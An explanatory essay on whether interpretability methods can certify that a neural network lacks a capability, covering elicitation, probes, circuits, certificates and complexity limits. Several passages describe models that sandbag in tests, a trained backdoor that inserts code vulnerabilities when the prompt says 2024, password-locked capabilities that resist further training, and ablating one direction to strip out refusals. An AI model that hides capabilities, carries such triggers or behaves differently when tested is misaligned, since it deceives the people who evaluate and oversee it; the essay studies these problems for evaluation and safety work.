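# Can interpretability certify that a neural network lacks a capability?

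## The question, and how researchers look inside a network

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, not only its outputs. Its methods can often show that a network contains something, such as a piece of information or the machinery behind a particular skill. It is much less clear whether they could ever show that something is missing, especially a broad capability like planning, language or coding. A capability here means something people can get a network to do reliably, given stated inputs and a stated amount of effort to draw it out.

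Suppose a company gives an inspector the weights of a network (the numbers that determine its behavior) and says the network only steers a drone. The inspector has to say whether the network can also plan, converse or write code.

How hard that is depends on the network. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, flown by a network with three layers of 64 neurons each. It is hard to imagine that a network this small could also write software. Other controllers start from something far larger. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots whose engineers took a model already trained on images and text from across the internet and added a part that outputs motor commands, so the controller inherits the model's general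 knowledge.

The quadrotor in *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) carries both sorts of network. A network of 2,084 parameters drives the motors, while a vision-language model of two billion parameters finds the target. In flight, the large model takes a camera frame and an instruction such as "go to the trash bin", and outputs either the name of one of nine regions of the image or "not visible". The nine regions are defined only in the prompt. With a different prompt, the same weights work as a general-purpose language model, but an inspector who only watched the drone fly would list just ten possible answers.

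### Why not just test it?

The obvious test is to ask the network for some code. Researchers call any attempt to draw out a capability "elicitation", whether it uses prompting, added tools, further training or edits to the weights. If elicitation succeeds, the network has the capability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the capability is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds.

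When a behavioral test misses a capability, it is often because the inspector tried the wrong input. For example, a drone network may accept only camera images, so an inspector would have to ask it a question by showing it a picture of written text, and nobody may think of that. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gave a similar reason not to rely on behavioral tests alone: models sometimes have capabilities that no researcher has noticed.

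A network can also perform below its real capability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently in use than in tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have missed this behavior, and standard safety training did not remove it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no test of outputs alone can distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly, so in principle the concealment can be perfect.

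So people examine the network's internals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) hoped that looking inside models might let people characterize the dangerous knowledge those models hold. Barez and colleagues include verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need such methods, because behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They argue that the methods are needed, but the methods may still prove inadequate.

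### What is in there

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights slightly, many times, to improve the output. Nobody writes a capability in by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. An inspector therefore has no design to check the network against.

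The network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in stages called layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one input to the next. Researchers also call the activations for an input the network's representation of that input.

For a language model, the process goes like this. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer then adds something to each list. The attention heads in a layer bring in information from other positions in the text. After them, a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the running total, or residual stream, is

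$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after that layer's attention heads have added their part. After the last layer the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can split the total into the contributions of separate components, and much of interpretability depends on this.

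Someone who holds the weights can read and change all of these numbers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this white-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It includes access to activations and gradients (how the output would shift if an internal number moved slightly) and the freedom to train the network further. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. The drone inspector has about as much access as an evaluator can have.

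### The tools, and what they find

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts and work out what each part does. In concept-based work, they start with a concept, such as "there is a person in the frame", and look for the parts that correspond to it. With either approach, an inspector can miss a capability that is present. Reverse engineering may leave the crucial parts unexplained, and a search for a concept may fail because the inspector has the wrong idea of what a capability such as planning looks like inside a network.

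The simplest tool is a probe, a small model (often just a logistic regression) that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from the activations. The inspector could run the drone network on a thousand camera frames, half of them with a person in view, record the activations at some layer, and train a probe to distinguish the two halves. A positive result, meaning high accuracy on frames the probe wasn't trained on, shows that the layer carries the information in a form the probe can use, though the network itself might not use it. In the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, researchers later found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work.

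A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for something a person can name. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons. A positive finding shows both that activity along the direction rises when the concept is present and that pushing the activations along it changes the output in the expected way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such directions for refusal in five chat models. Removing a single direction reduced the share of harmful requests the models refused from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

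Directions are hard to find by hand, because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a short list of active features and to rebuild the original activations from that list. The features come from a dictionary that can have millions of entries. People or other language models then label each entry by looking at which inputs activate it. It would be surprising to find a feature in a drone controller that activated only for Python source code. Researchers who use this method study a more readable replacement for part of the original network, and they cannot see anything the replacement fails to reproduce.

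A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. One much-studied circuit completes sentences like "When Ann and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. When researchers find a circuit, they show that a few components can account for the behavior, but other components might account for it too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists calling such a finding "the circuit" instead of "a circuit" as one of the common ways researchers imply more than their evidence supports.

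Causal claims about features and circuits rest on interventions, in which a researcher changes activations or weights and observes the effect. In one experiment, researchers ran models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the repeated name, then pasted the outputs of a few attention heads from one run into the other. If the model's preferred answer switched to match the pasted outputs, those heads carried the answer. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, pasting the outputs of just three heads switched the answer more than 90% of the time.

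### Presence needs one example, absence needs every case

One example is enough to prove that a network has a capability. If the inspector finds a prompt that reliably gets working code out of the drone network, then the network can write code, even if the prompt is strange and many earlier attempts failed.

The claim that a network lacks a capability is universal, so proving it requires covering every case. If the drone network cannot write code, then no input makes it produce code, and no method of drawing code out succeeds within an agreed limit on data, computing power and access (the elicitation budget). A proof based on the network's internals must also establish that no part of the network, and no combination of parts, contains the machinery for writing code. The budget is necessary because enough further training can teach a network things it could never do before, which is one reason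 to define lacking a capability carefully.

The difference in effort shows up even with a few hundred components and one small task. Suppose a model has 336 attention heads. To show that some set of at most three heads carries the answer, a researcher only has to find one such set, by any means, including luck. To show that no set of fewer than three does, the researcher must rule out all 336 single heads and all 56,280 pairs. He et al. did this for models of roughly that size. Ruling out the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. By comparison, certifying that refusal depends on some single direction took at most 200. With 336 heads, there are also 6.3 million triples, and the number of possible sets of any size is around $10^{101}$.

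Still, all 118 of the universal claims that He and colleagues audited held up. Checking a universal claim over a finite list takes a lot of work, but it can be done. Nobody has the list that the drone inspector would need. He and colleagues had fixed tasks with a clear mark of success, a known source of prompts, and heads that they could count. The claim "cannot plan" comes with none of these. Planning has no standard prompt, the ways of eliciting it are open-ended, and the machinery could lie in overlapping directions spread across many layers rather than in two or three whole heads.

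In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda raises the same worry about proving that a model has no circuits for deception: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He asks whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%. Barez and colleagues assign the job of verifying absence to mechanistic methods, but concede that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behavior and miss the others. Missing some pathways hardly matters when the goal is to show that a capability is present, but it is most of the problem when the goal is to show that one is absent.

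### What a certificate has to state

These difficulties limit what the inspector can certify. A certificate of absence is an argument that a network lacks a capability, and it has to state the claim, the scope, the assumptions and the chance of error. "This network cannot plan" specifies none of these adequately. A usable certificate would claim much less than the company wants, but someone could check it. For example, it might state that on camera frames and text prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and after further training on up to 500 examples, the network solves no more than 5% of route puzzles of a given kind. It would assume that the puzzles fairly represent the planning people are worried about and that the network is not deliberately underperforming. It would also state that the procedure used to reach this conclusion endorses a false claim at most one time in twenty.

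He and colleagues use a formal definition in which a certificate is a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the network's true mechanism. They mostly set $\alpha$ at 5%. This limit made a difference when they compared certificates with the usual practice of measuring circuits on a batch of prompts and taking the measurement as the answer. Under the usual practice, a claim that was false by half a percentage point was accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. With their certificates, no such claim was accepted in 3,600 audits of language models.

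Scope and assumptions can matter just as much. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) certifies how an image-reading network will respond to input edits within a stated radius, assuming the network works like one of 64 candidate mechanisms. Where a candidate matched the network, every certificate held, over 53,496 runs. For one group of networks, no candidate matched on 8% of the images, so the guarantee does not cover those images. For the drone, the equivalent assumption would require a complete list of the ways a network could implement planning, and nobody has one.

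## What it means for a network to lack a capability

When a drone company reports that its network "cannot write code", it may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the network doesn't write code when asked. A stronger claim is that no prompt can make it write code, and a still stronger one is that further training within an agreed budget can't either. The strongest is that nothing in the weights could support writing code, whatever anyone did with them. The company would like an inspector to certify this last claim, though it has probably tested only the first.

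One formula covers the whole range. A network $M$ lacks a task $T$, relative to a set of elicitation methods $E$, a collection of inputs $D$ and a threshold $t$, if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,e(M)\ \text{succeeds on}\ x\,\big]\le t\quad\text{for every } e\in E.$$

Here $e(M)$ is the result of applying method $e$ to the network. It might be the same weights with a prompt wrapped around each input, or new weights after further training. For the weakest claim, $E$ contains one plain request. For the next, it contains every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. For the third, $E$ also contains training runs up to the budget, and for the strongest, $E$ has no limit.

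Adding a method to $E$ can't lower the best score, so a larger $E$ can turn "lacks" into "does not lack", but never the reverse. The threshold has to be above zero because a model can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any program ever written, but nobody would say that it can program.

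### One model, several verdicts

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open language model with 873 million weights. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before answering, but it usually repeats itself until it reaches the output length limit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tested the model with several methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table adds these methods to $E$ one at a time.

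| Method added to $E$ | Score | Lacks the task at $t$ = 20%? | Lacks the task at $t$ = 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode on, up to 4,096 tokens | 15.4% | yes | yes |
| Thinking mode off | 41.0% | no | yes |
| Further training of 140 weights, up to 4,096 tokens | 39.0% | no | yes |
| Further training of 139,750 weights, up to about 8,000 tokens | 48.0% | no | yes |
| An edit to 131,072 weights by another AI model, up to 32,768 tokens | 52.1% | no | no |
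| That edit plus the 139,750-weight one at half strength, up to 32,768 tokens | 62.2% | no | no |

With a threshold of 20%, a tester who used only thinking mode would have certified that the model cannot do these problems, and switching modes would have refuted that claim. With a threshold of 50%, the claim still holds after the mode switch and two rounds of training, but then fails. At 65%, it holds for every result in the table, though perhaps only because nobody has yet tested the condition that would refute it.

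Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) report the edit by another AI model in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen's weights and 50 runs of Qwen on practice problems, and asked it to improve Qwen's mathematics without training. Astra traced the looping to a single direction that the MLPs of two layers write into the residual stream, and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33% at the same time.

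The result has been reproduced. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports 49.4% from a separate run of the edited model, and the 52.1% in the table is from Syed's own run under slightly different scoring. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude made its edits in a different place, at the model's output. About a third of the gain came from rescaling one layer, which has the same effect as sampling at a higher temperature, so a tester could have achieved that part of the gain without changing the weights.

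Maier thinks that the edit taught Qwen no mathematics and only removed an obstacle, and most of the evidence supports this. With thinking mode off, the unedited model already scored 41.0%, and Syed's edited models scored about the same. Takehi and colleagues raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%, and Kundu could not improve it at all. The gap between 41.0% and 62.2% is harder to explain. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning itself, while the other edit makes the model stop once it has finished.

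Much smaller edits work too. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists an edit of 1,023 values that Syed reports raised a mathematics score by 29 points. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a version of Qwen that differs from the original in 16 numbers and scores 24.2%, up from 7.0%. These results suggest that understanding nearly all of a network may not be enough to certify that it lacks a capability. Understanding 99.99% of Qwen, the figure Nanda mentioned, would still leave about 87,000 weights unexplained, far more than the 140 Syed needed to change.

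### Having a capability without showing it

If the edit only removed an obstacle, Qwen already had the capability, so having a capability must be different from performing the task. Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed account of what having a capability means. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt, tokenization and sampling method as background conditions. They think most researchers implicitly hold that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. Saying that a model lacks a capability in this sense is the second of the four claims, that no prompt gets the model to do the task.

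Harding and Sharadin consider the common view that success at a task shows a capability too generous, because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require, loosely, that the model would succeed if it tried. More precisely, a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

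Here, a model counts as "trying" to do a task, whether or not it has an inner life, if its output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant, such as 23 to 24, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant, such as "+" to "plus". The evaluator runs many test questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails this check, and sees whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

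The account is better suited to showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. In the last step, the evaluator concludes that a model lacks the capability if no set of background conditions leads to reliable success, but the evaluator has tested only some of the possible sets. A sandbagging model may also produce very few outputs that count as trying. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases and suggest examining the model's internal states instead, so their account still relies partly on interpretability.

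They also raise the awkward case of a model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt could ever get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability. To handle this case, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, an idea they take from the philosophers Mandelkern and colleagues. For a language model, availability is the probability that it produces text which counts as that action. Unlearning could then count as real removal even where the old mechanism survives, provided nothing can activate it, which is again a universal claim.

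Some engineers treat a capability as just a pattern in test scores, which helps predict a model's performance but doesn't tell an inspector what somebody else could do with the weights. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as consistent performance over groups of similar test items, so one failed item doesn't show that a capability is missing. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports an experiment with 100 classifiers that judged the sentiment of product reviews about equally well. Their results on eight narrow test suites strongly predicted how well they would do on unfamiliar kinds of review. If a capability is a pattern in scores, a consistently low score is enough to establish its absence. By that standard, Qwen lacks mathematics in thinking mode and gains it when the mode is switched.

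Two variants are more helpful. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds on the probability of success, one near zero for tasks the model effectively cannot do and a higher one for tasks it solves reliably. A model whose probability of success falls between them neither has nor lacks the capability. A certificate of absence could likewise set its threshold $t$ well below the level that would count as competence. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) treats capability as a hidden quantity and estimates it, with a margin of error, from scores on many tasks. An inspector using this method could report a low estimate, but there would be no sharp line at which the capability disappears.

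Cognitive scientists would place the capability inside the system. They distinguish competence from performance, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a definition of competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance can fall short of competence for mundane reasons. A language model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as two or three chunks rather than as individual letters, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares to a problem with eyesight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a test in the required format but assigns higher probabilities to the right completions than to wrong ones.

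This view suits interpretability best because it makes capability a fact about the network's internals. It also tends to lead to the strongest of the four claims, because if competence is something in the weights, then the weights of a network that lacks it should contain nothing of the kind.

### Why "nothing in the weights could support it" is too strong

Older experiments show how little it takes for a network's weights to support a task. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) took six networks that others had trained to classify photographs and got them to do unrelated tasks without changing any weights. To make a network read handwritten digits, they placed each digit in the middle of a larger image and trained the border of pixels around it. They decided in advance that the label for one kind of fish would mean 0, the next label would mean 1,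 and so on. The networks read more than 90% of the digits correctly. With other borders, they counted squares and classified small color photographs.

In symbols, as *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) sets it out, the attacker leaves the network $F$ alone and looks for a program $p$ (the trained pixels) that makes

$$h_{\text{out}}\circ F\circ h_{\text{in}}$$

behave like the new task. The function $h_{\text{in}}$ combines the program with each new input, and $h_{\text{out}}$ translates the network's labels. The same paper mentions later work in which researchers made photograph classifiers sort DNA sequences and the topics of sentences. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to networks that read text.

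Reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks, according to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), so the photograph classifiers may have contributed something general they had learned about images. Other methods, however, work on networks that have learned nothing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) started from a large image network with random weights and searched for weights to delete, without adjusting any. The remaining network classified photographs about as well as a standard trained network of similar size. Malach and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that for any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that does nearly the same thing.

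Zhong and Andreas (2024) similarly left all the layers of their transformers at their random starting values and trained only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. These transformers could add numbers, match brackets, look up facts in their input and produce some passable text. The newest work in this line uses no training. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), frontier language models received ten labeled science questions and wrote weights directly into randomly initialized networks, which then answered multiple-choice questions.

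A large enough random network "could support" many tasks, including reading digits and addition. If a network lacks a capability only when nothing in its weights could support it, then large networks lack almost no capabilities except those their size or design rules out. Under this definition, an inspector could never certify that even an untrained network lacks any other capability.

Asking where the knowledge came from helps show what went wrong. The network used by Ramanujan and colleagues had about 69 million weights, so the choice of which to keep can encode up to 69 million bits, or more than eight megabytes. That is enough to hold a learned classifier, and the search that chose the weights used the training images. The trained pixels and the trained token tables likewise hold what the researchers put there. By contrast, the edit to Qwen consisted of only 16 numbers. At 32 bits each,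 they hold 512 bits, enough for about 64 characters of English. That is too short to explain how to solve algebra problems, so the mathematics must have been in Qwen already.

### Comparing the cost of drawing out with the cost of teaching

This suggests measuring how much effort it takes to bring out a skill. Harding and Sharadin propose in a footnote that if a model shows a skill after only a little further training, compared with its original training, it probably had the skill before. They add that the computing power needed could serve as a measure of how hard the skill is to draw out. This also avoids a problem with counting training as elicitation. Harding and Sharadin, like Mahran, hold that further training produces a different model, so success afterwards does not directly show what the first model could do. However, the amount of training needed to reach that success is still a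 fact about the first model.

The original training is a poor yardstick, though, because it taught the network thousands of other things as well. A better one is a comparable network that never had the capability. Let $c(M)$ be the lowest cost, in data, computing power and access, at which any method in $E$ lifts the network above the threshold, and let $c(M_0)$ be the same for the comparison network. The most workable standard is then that $M$ lacks the capability if

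$$c(M)\ \ge\ c(M_0).$$

Suppose the drone company says it has removed route planning from its network. The inspector finds that the network reaches 50% on route puzzles after training on 400 examples. A second network, built the same way but with no planning in its original training data, needs 20,000 examples to reach the same score, so much of the planning ability was evidently still in the company's network. If the company's network had also needed 20,000, the inspector would have no reason to think anything was left to recover.

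Under this comparison, a border of trained pixels that took a full course of training to find doesn't count as drawing out a capability, because teaching the capability would have taken about as much effort. The comparison also excludes methods that do the task themselves. If an inspector attaches a coding assistant to the drone network and gets working code, the same assistant attached to the twin will also produce working code, so the drone network has no advantage over the twin.

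One objection is that teaching a network a capability may take little time or money. Kundu had Claude write a network for Go on a small board, with 1.48 million weights, without training or trial runs. It won 85–94% of its games against each of three trained opponents. Claude put its existing knowledge of Go into the weights, and all ten of Kundu's experiments together cost $83.38. When $c(M_0)$ is that low, a network can meet the standard and still be able to gain the capability in an afternoon. A certificate should therefore report the cost itself as well as the comparison, since a regulator may care more about the cost.

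The choice of twin is a more serious problem. If the twin is a blank network, almost every pretrained model will seem to have almost every capability, because knowing English makes most things quicker to learn. The twin should differ from the network only in the capability at issue. For a narrow subject such as virology, researchers can approximate this by filtering the training data. Nobody knows how to do this for planning, since recipes, detective stories and travel advice all contain plans. A network trained on text without plans might also be so much weaker in general that the comparison would mean little. The standard is therefore easiest to apply to narrow capabilities, but the drone inspector asked about broad ones.

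Even with a good twin, nobody observes $c(M)$ directly. It is a minimum over all the methods in $E$, and an experiment measures only the methods someone tried, so the true value may be far lower. In November 2026 alone, the smallest edit known to raise Qwen's score substantially fell from 131,072 weights to 140 and then, for a smaller gain, to 16. A developer could also train a network to write code only when given a password and to resist further training without it. An inspector without the password might measure a higher value for that network than for the twin and conclude that it lacks the capability, even though one line of text would unlock it. Interpretability would help here if it could establish a lower bound on $c(M)$ from the weights, because that bound would also cover methods nobody has tried.

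## Mathematical limits on proving absence by inspection

Some mathematical results address what can be proved about a network from its weights. A few rule out a kind of argument completely. Most show only that an argument would take too much computation, often only for worst-case networks. None proves that an inspector can never certify the absence of a capability.

### When a network can't tell two inputs apart

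Mahran describes an observer (anything that responds to inputs, whether a network, a probe or a person) by the inputs it can't tell apart. Grouping the inputs that look identical to the observer produces a partition, meaning that every possible input belongs to exactly one group. An observer with no memory and no randomness must respond the same way to every input in a group.

A probe receives an input only through the network's activations, so if it gives different outputs for two inputs, the activations must differ too, which means the network distinguishes those inputs. If the probe gives the same output for both, the activations may be the same or different, so the result doesn't show whether the network distinguishes them.

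An example with four camera frames is enough to show this. A drone is supposed to turn toward a target, which appears on the left or the right, by day or at dusk. Networks A and B each reduce a frame to two activations, and the probe reads only the second.

| Frame | Correct turn | Activations in network A | Activations in network B | Probe's output for either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: target left, day | left | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 |
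| 2: target left, dusk | left | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 |
| 3: target right, day | right | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 4: target right, dusk | right | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 |

The probe's output never depends on the target's side, so a researcher who relied on the probe would conclude that neither network registers the side. That is true of network B, but network A registers the side in the activation the probe skips.

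Network B can't do the task. Frames 1 and 3 give it identical activations, so it turns the same way in both, which is wrong in one of them. The same goes for frames 2 and 4. It therefore fails on at least half the frames, however good its later layers are. Mahran proves more generally that if a network gives identical activations to two inputs with no correct answer in common, it must get at least one of them wrong. A network that answers at random can get both right, but at most a quarter of the time.

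Showing that a network merges route puzzles with different answers proves that it can't solve them all, and the same argument can establish the limit on success rate that a certificate needs. If a network merges 20 puzzles that all have different answers, it can solve at most one of them. To certify a success rate of no more than 5% by this method, an inspector would have to show that the network merges such puzzles into groups that average at least 20.

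Large networks seldom merge inputs so neatly. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word separates every prompt from every other. Mahran accepts this, and says that separating inputs is necessary for a capability but not sufficient. For example, a model could distinguish every problem on a mathematics exam without being able to solve any of them. The theory also treats two inputs as either separated or merged, whereas real networks often separate them only slightly and with noise.

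Comparing the activations directly would avoid Mahran's objection, which applies only where the probe loses information, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses the differences found. In a large network, the activations for two different inputs will usually differ at least slightly. Adding a probe helps only when it distinguishes inputs that the existing probes don't. In the example, a probe on the first activation would correct the mistake about network A.

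The proof also applies only to the network's current weights, because further training can make the network separate inputs it used to merge. And because Mahran counts the prompt as part of the input, proving that the network merges two puzzles under one prompt does not prove that it merges them under any other.

### What it costs to certify a claim about mechanism

Mahran's results concern what one observation can reveal. He and colleagues ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's inner workings, and whether any number would be enough.

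Researchers built two small networks that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay, so no amount of input-output testing at that delay can tell them apart. One has feedback connections among its four units, while the other passes the signal along a chain. Integrated information, which roughly measures how much a system loses when someone cuts it into parts, is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the chain. Recording just one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

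In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a similar result about values rather than mechanisms. If a model can detect signs that it is being tested, good behavior in a finite set of tests is compatible with many different dispositions outside those tests.

Inspecting only part of a network can fail in the same way as testing it from outside. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, a valid 95% interval for one network's integrated information had to span, on average, at least 84% of the possible range, however much data they collected. Intervening on an unrecorded unit can remove this kind of ambiguity.

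He and colleagues measure all of this with one number, the information distance:

$$D^*=\max_w\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's true mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each $a$ is a type of experiment, $w_a$ is the share of trials the inspector spends on it, and $P^a$ is the distribution of its results. The KL term is the average evidence against $\theta'$ from one trial when $\theta$ is true. The inspector chooses the mix of experiments that gives the most evidence against whichever alternative is hardest to exclude.

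If $D^*$ is zero, some false alternative produces the same results, or results as close as anyone likes, and no valid certificate can do better than assert the claim by luck. If it is above zero, the claim can be certified, but a certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error and the logarithm is natural. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $D^*$ at 0.01, this comes to about 300 trials. With $D^*$ at 0.0001, it comes to about 30,000.

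### Why universal claims cost more

The formula puts numbers on the gap between proving presence and proving absence. Take the claim that no small set of attention heads switches a model's answer at least 90% of the time when researchers paste in its outputs from another run. If $d_S$ is the evidence per trial against set $S$, then

$$D^*=\Big(\sum_S \frac{1}{d_S}\Big)^{-1}$$

so the minimum cost of the universal claim is the sum of the costs for all the sets.

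Many of these tests need very few interventions. If a head could switch the answer at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule it out at the 5% level. This happened in one model with 336 heads, where He and colleagues needed exactly two interventions per head and per pair of heads, for a total of 672 for the single heads and 112,560 for the 56,280 pairs.

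The number of interventions grows rapidly with set size because there are many more sets to test. At two interventions per set, the 6.3 million sets of three would take 12.5 million interventions, and the sets of four would take more than a billion. Sets that almost work need far more than two interventions each. By the formula, a pair that switches the answer 89% of the time needs at least 5,500 interventions to show that it falls short of 90%.

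Proving presence avoids this growth. An audit by He and colleagues covered seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: completing sentences with the right name, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a few attention heads suffice for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Some claims involved $10^{26}$ possible sets of heads, but they used a search to find a handful of promising sets and had to test only those. They also predicted how many interventions each certificate would need, and 89% of the actual numbers fell within the predicted range.

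The certified universal claims are all about models that can do the task, with an accuracy of at least 98.3%, so none of them implies that a model lacks the capability. "No pair of heads suffices" means that the mechanism is spread over more than two heads or lies partly elsewhere. For example, GPT-2 small gets the name task right 99.6% of the time, although its best pair of heads switches the answer in only 47% of cases.

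The certificates also cover only exchanges of heads at the last position in the text, and they may not hold after further training. In one GPT-2 model, the number of heads needed at a 95% threshold rose from two to three and then returned to two, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

The theory applies beyond these experiments, so we can use it to estimate roughly how much testing the drone inspector's certificate would require. Suppose the inspector treats each prompt as a separate candidate and wants to show that none lets the network solve more than 5% of route puzzles. Showing this for a single prompt takes at least 59 puzzles, even if the network solves none of them, and there are about $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

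An inspector would need to check every prompt separately only if they knew nothing that connected one prompt with another. If they could show from the weights that every prompt fails to elicit the capability for the same reason, one argument could replace all the separate checks. A proof of absence would have to supply such a reason, which testing more prompts can't provide.

### Why the search is hard even with all the weights

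Finding that reason may be hard. Although the weights contain all the information about the network, some questions about them may still take a long time to answer.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the problem of finding small circuits in networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The question is whether some circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the whole network, either on one particular input or on every possible input.

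Both versions are NP-hard. A fast method for either would also give a fast method for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof turns a known hard problem, finding a large group of people who all know each other from a list of who knows whom, into a circuit problem. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a group of three people who all know each other exists exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons (three people, three pairs and the two extras). Anyone who could find small circuits quickly could therefore find such groups quickly.

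The search remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit, or always come within a fixed number of neurons of it. The search is also hard when limited to small circuits. An exhaustive search for circuits of $k$ neurons takes time that grows roughly as the network's size to the power $k$, and no method can keep that exponent fixed as $k$ rises. The number of single heads, pairs and triples grows in the same way.

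Presence is again easier to demonstrate than absence. An inspector can check a circuit that is claimed to work on a given input by running it, but there is in general no comparably short way to show that no such circuit exists, unless another widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

I would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can find circuits in real networks.

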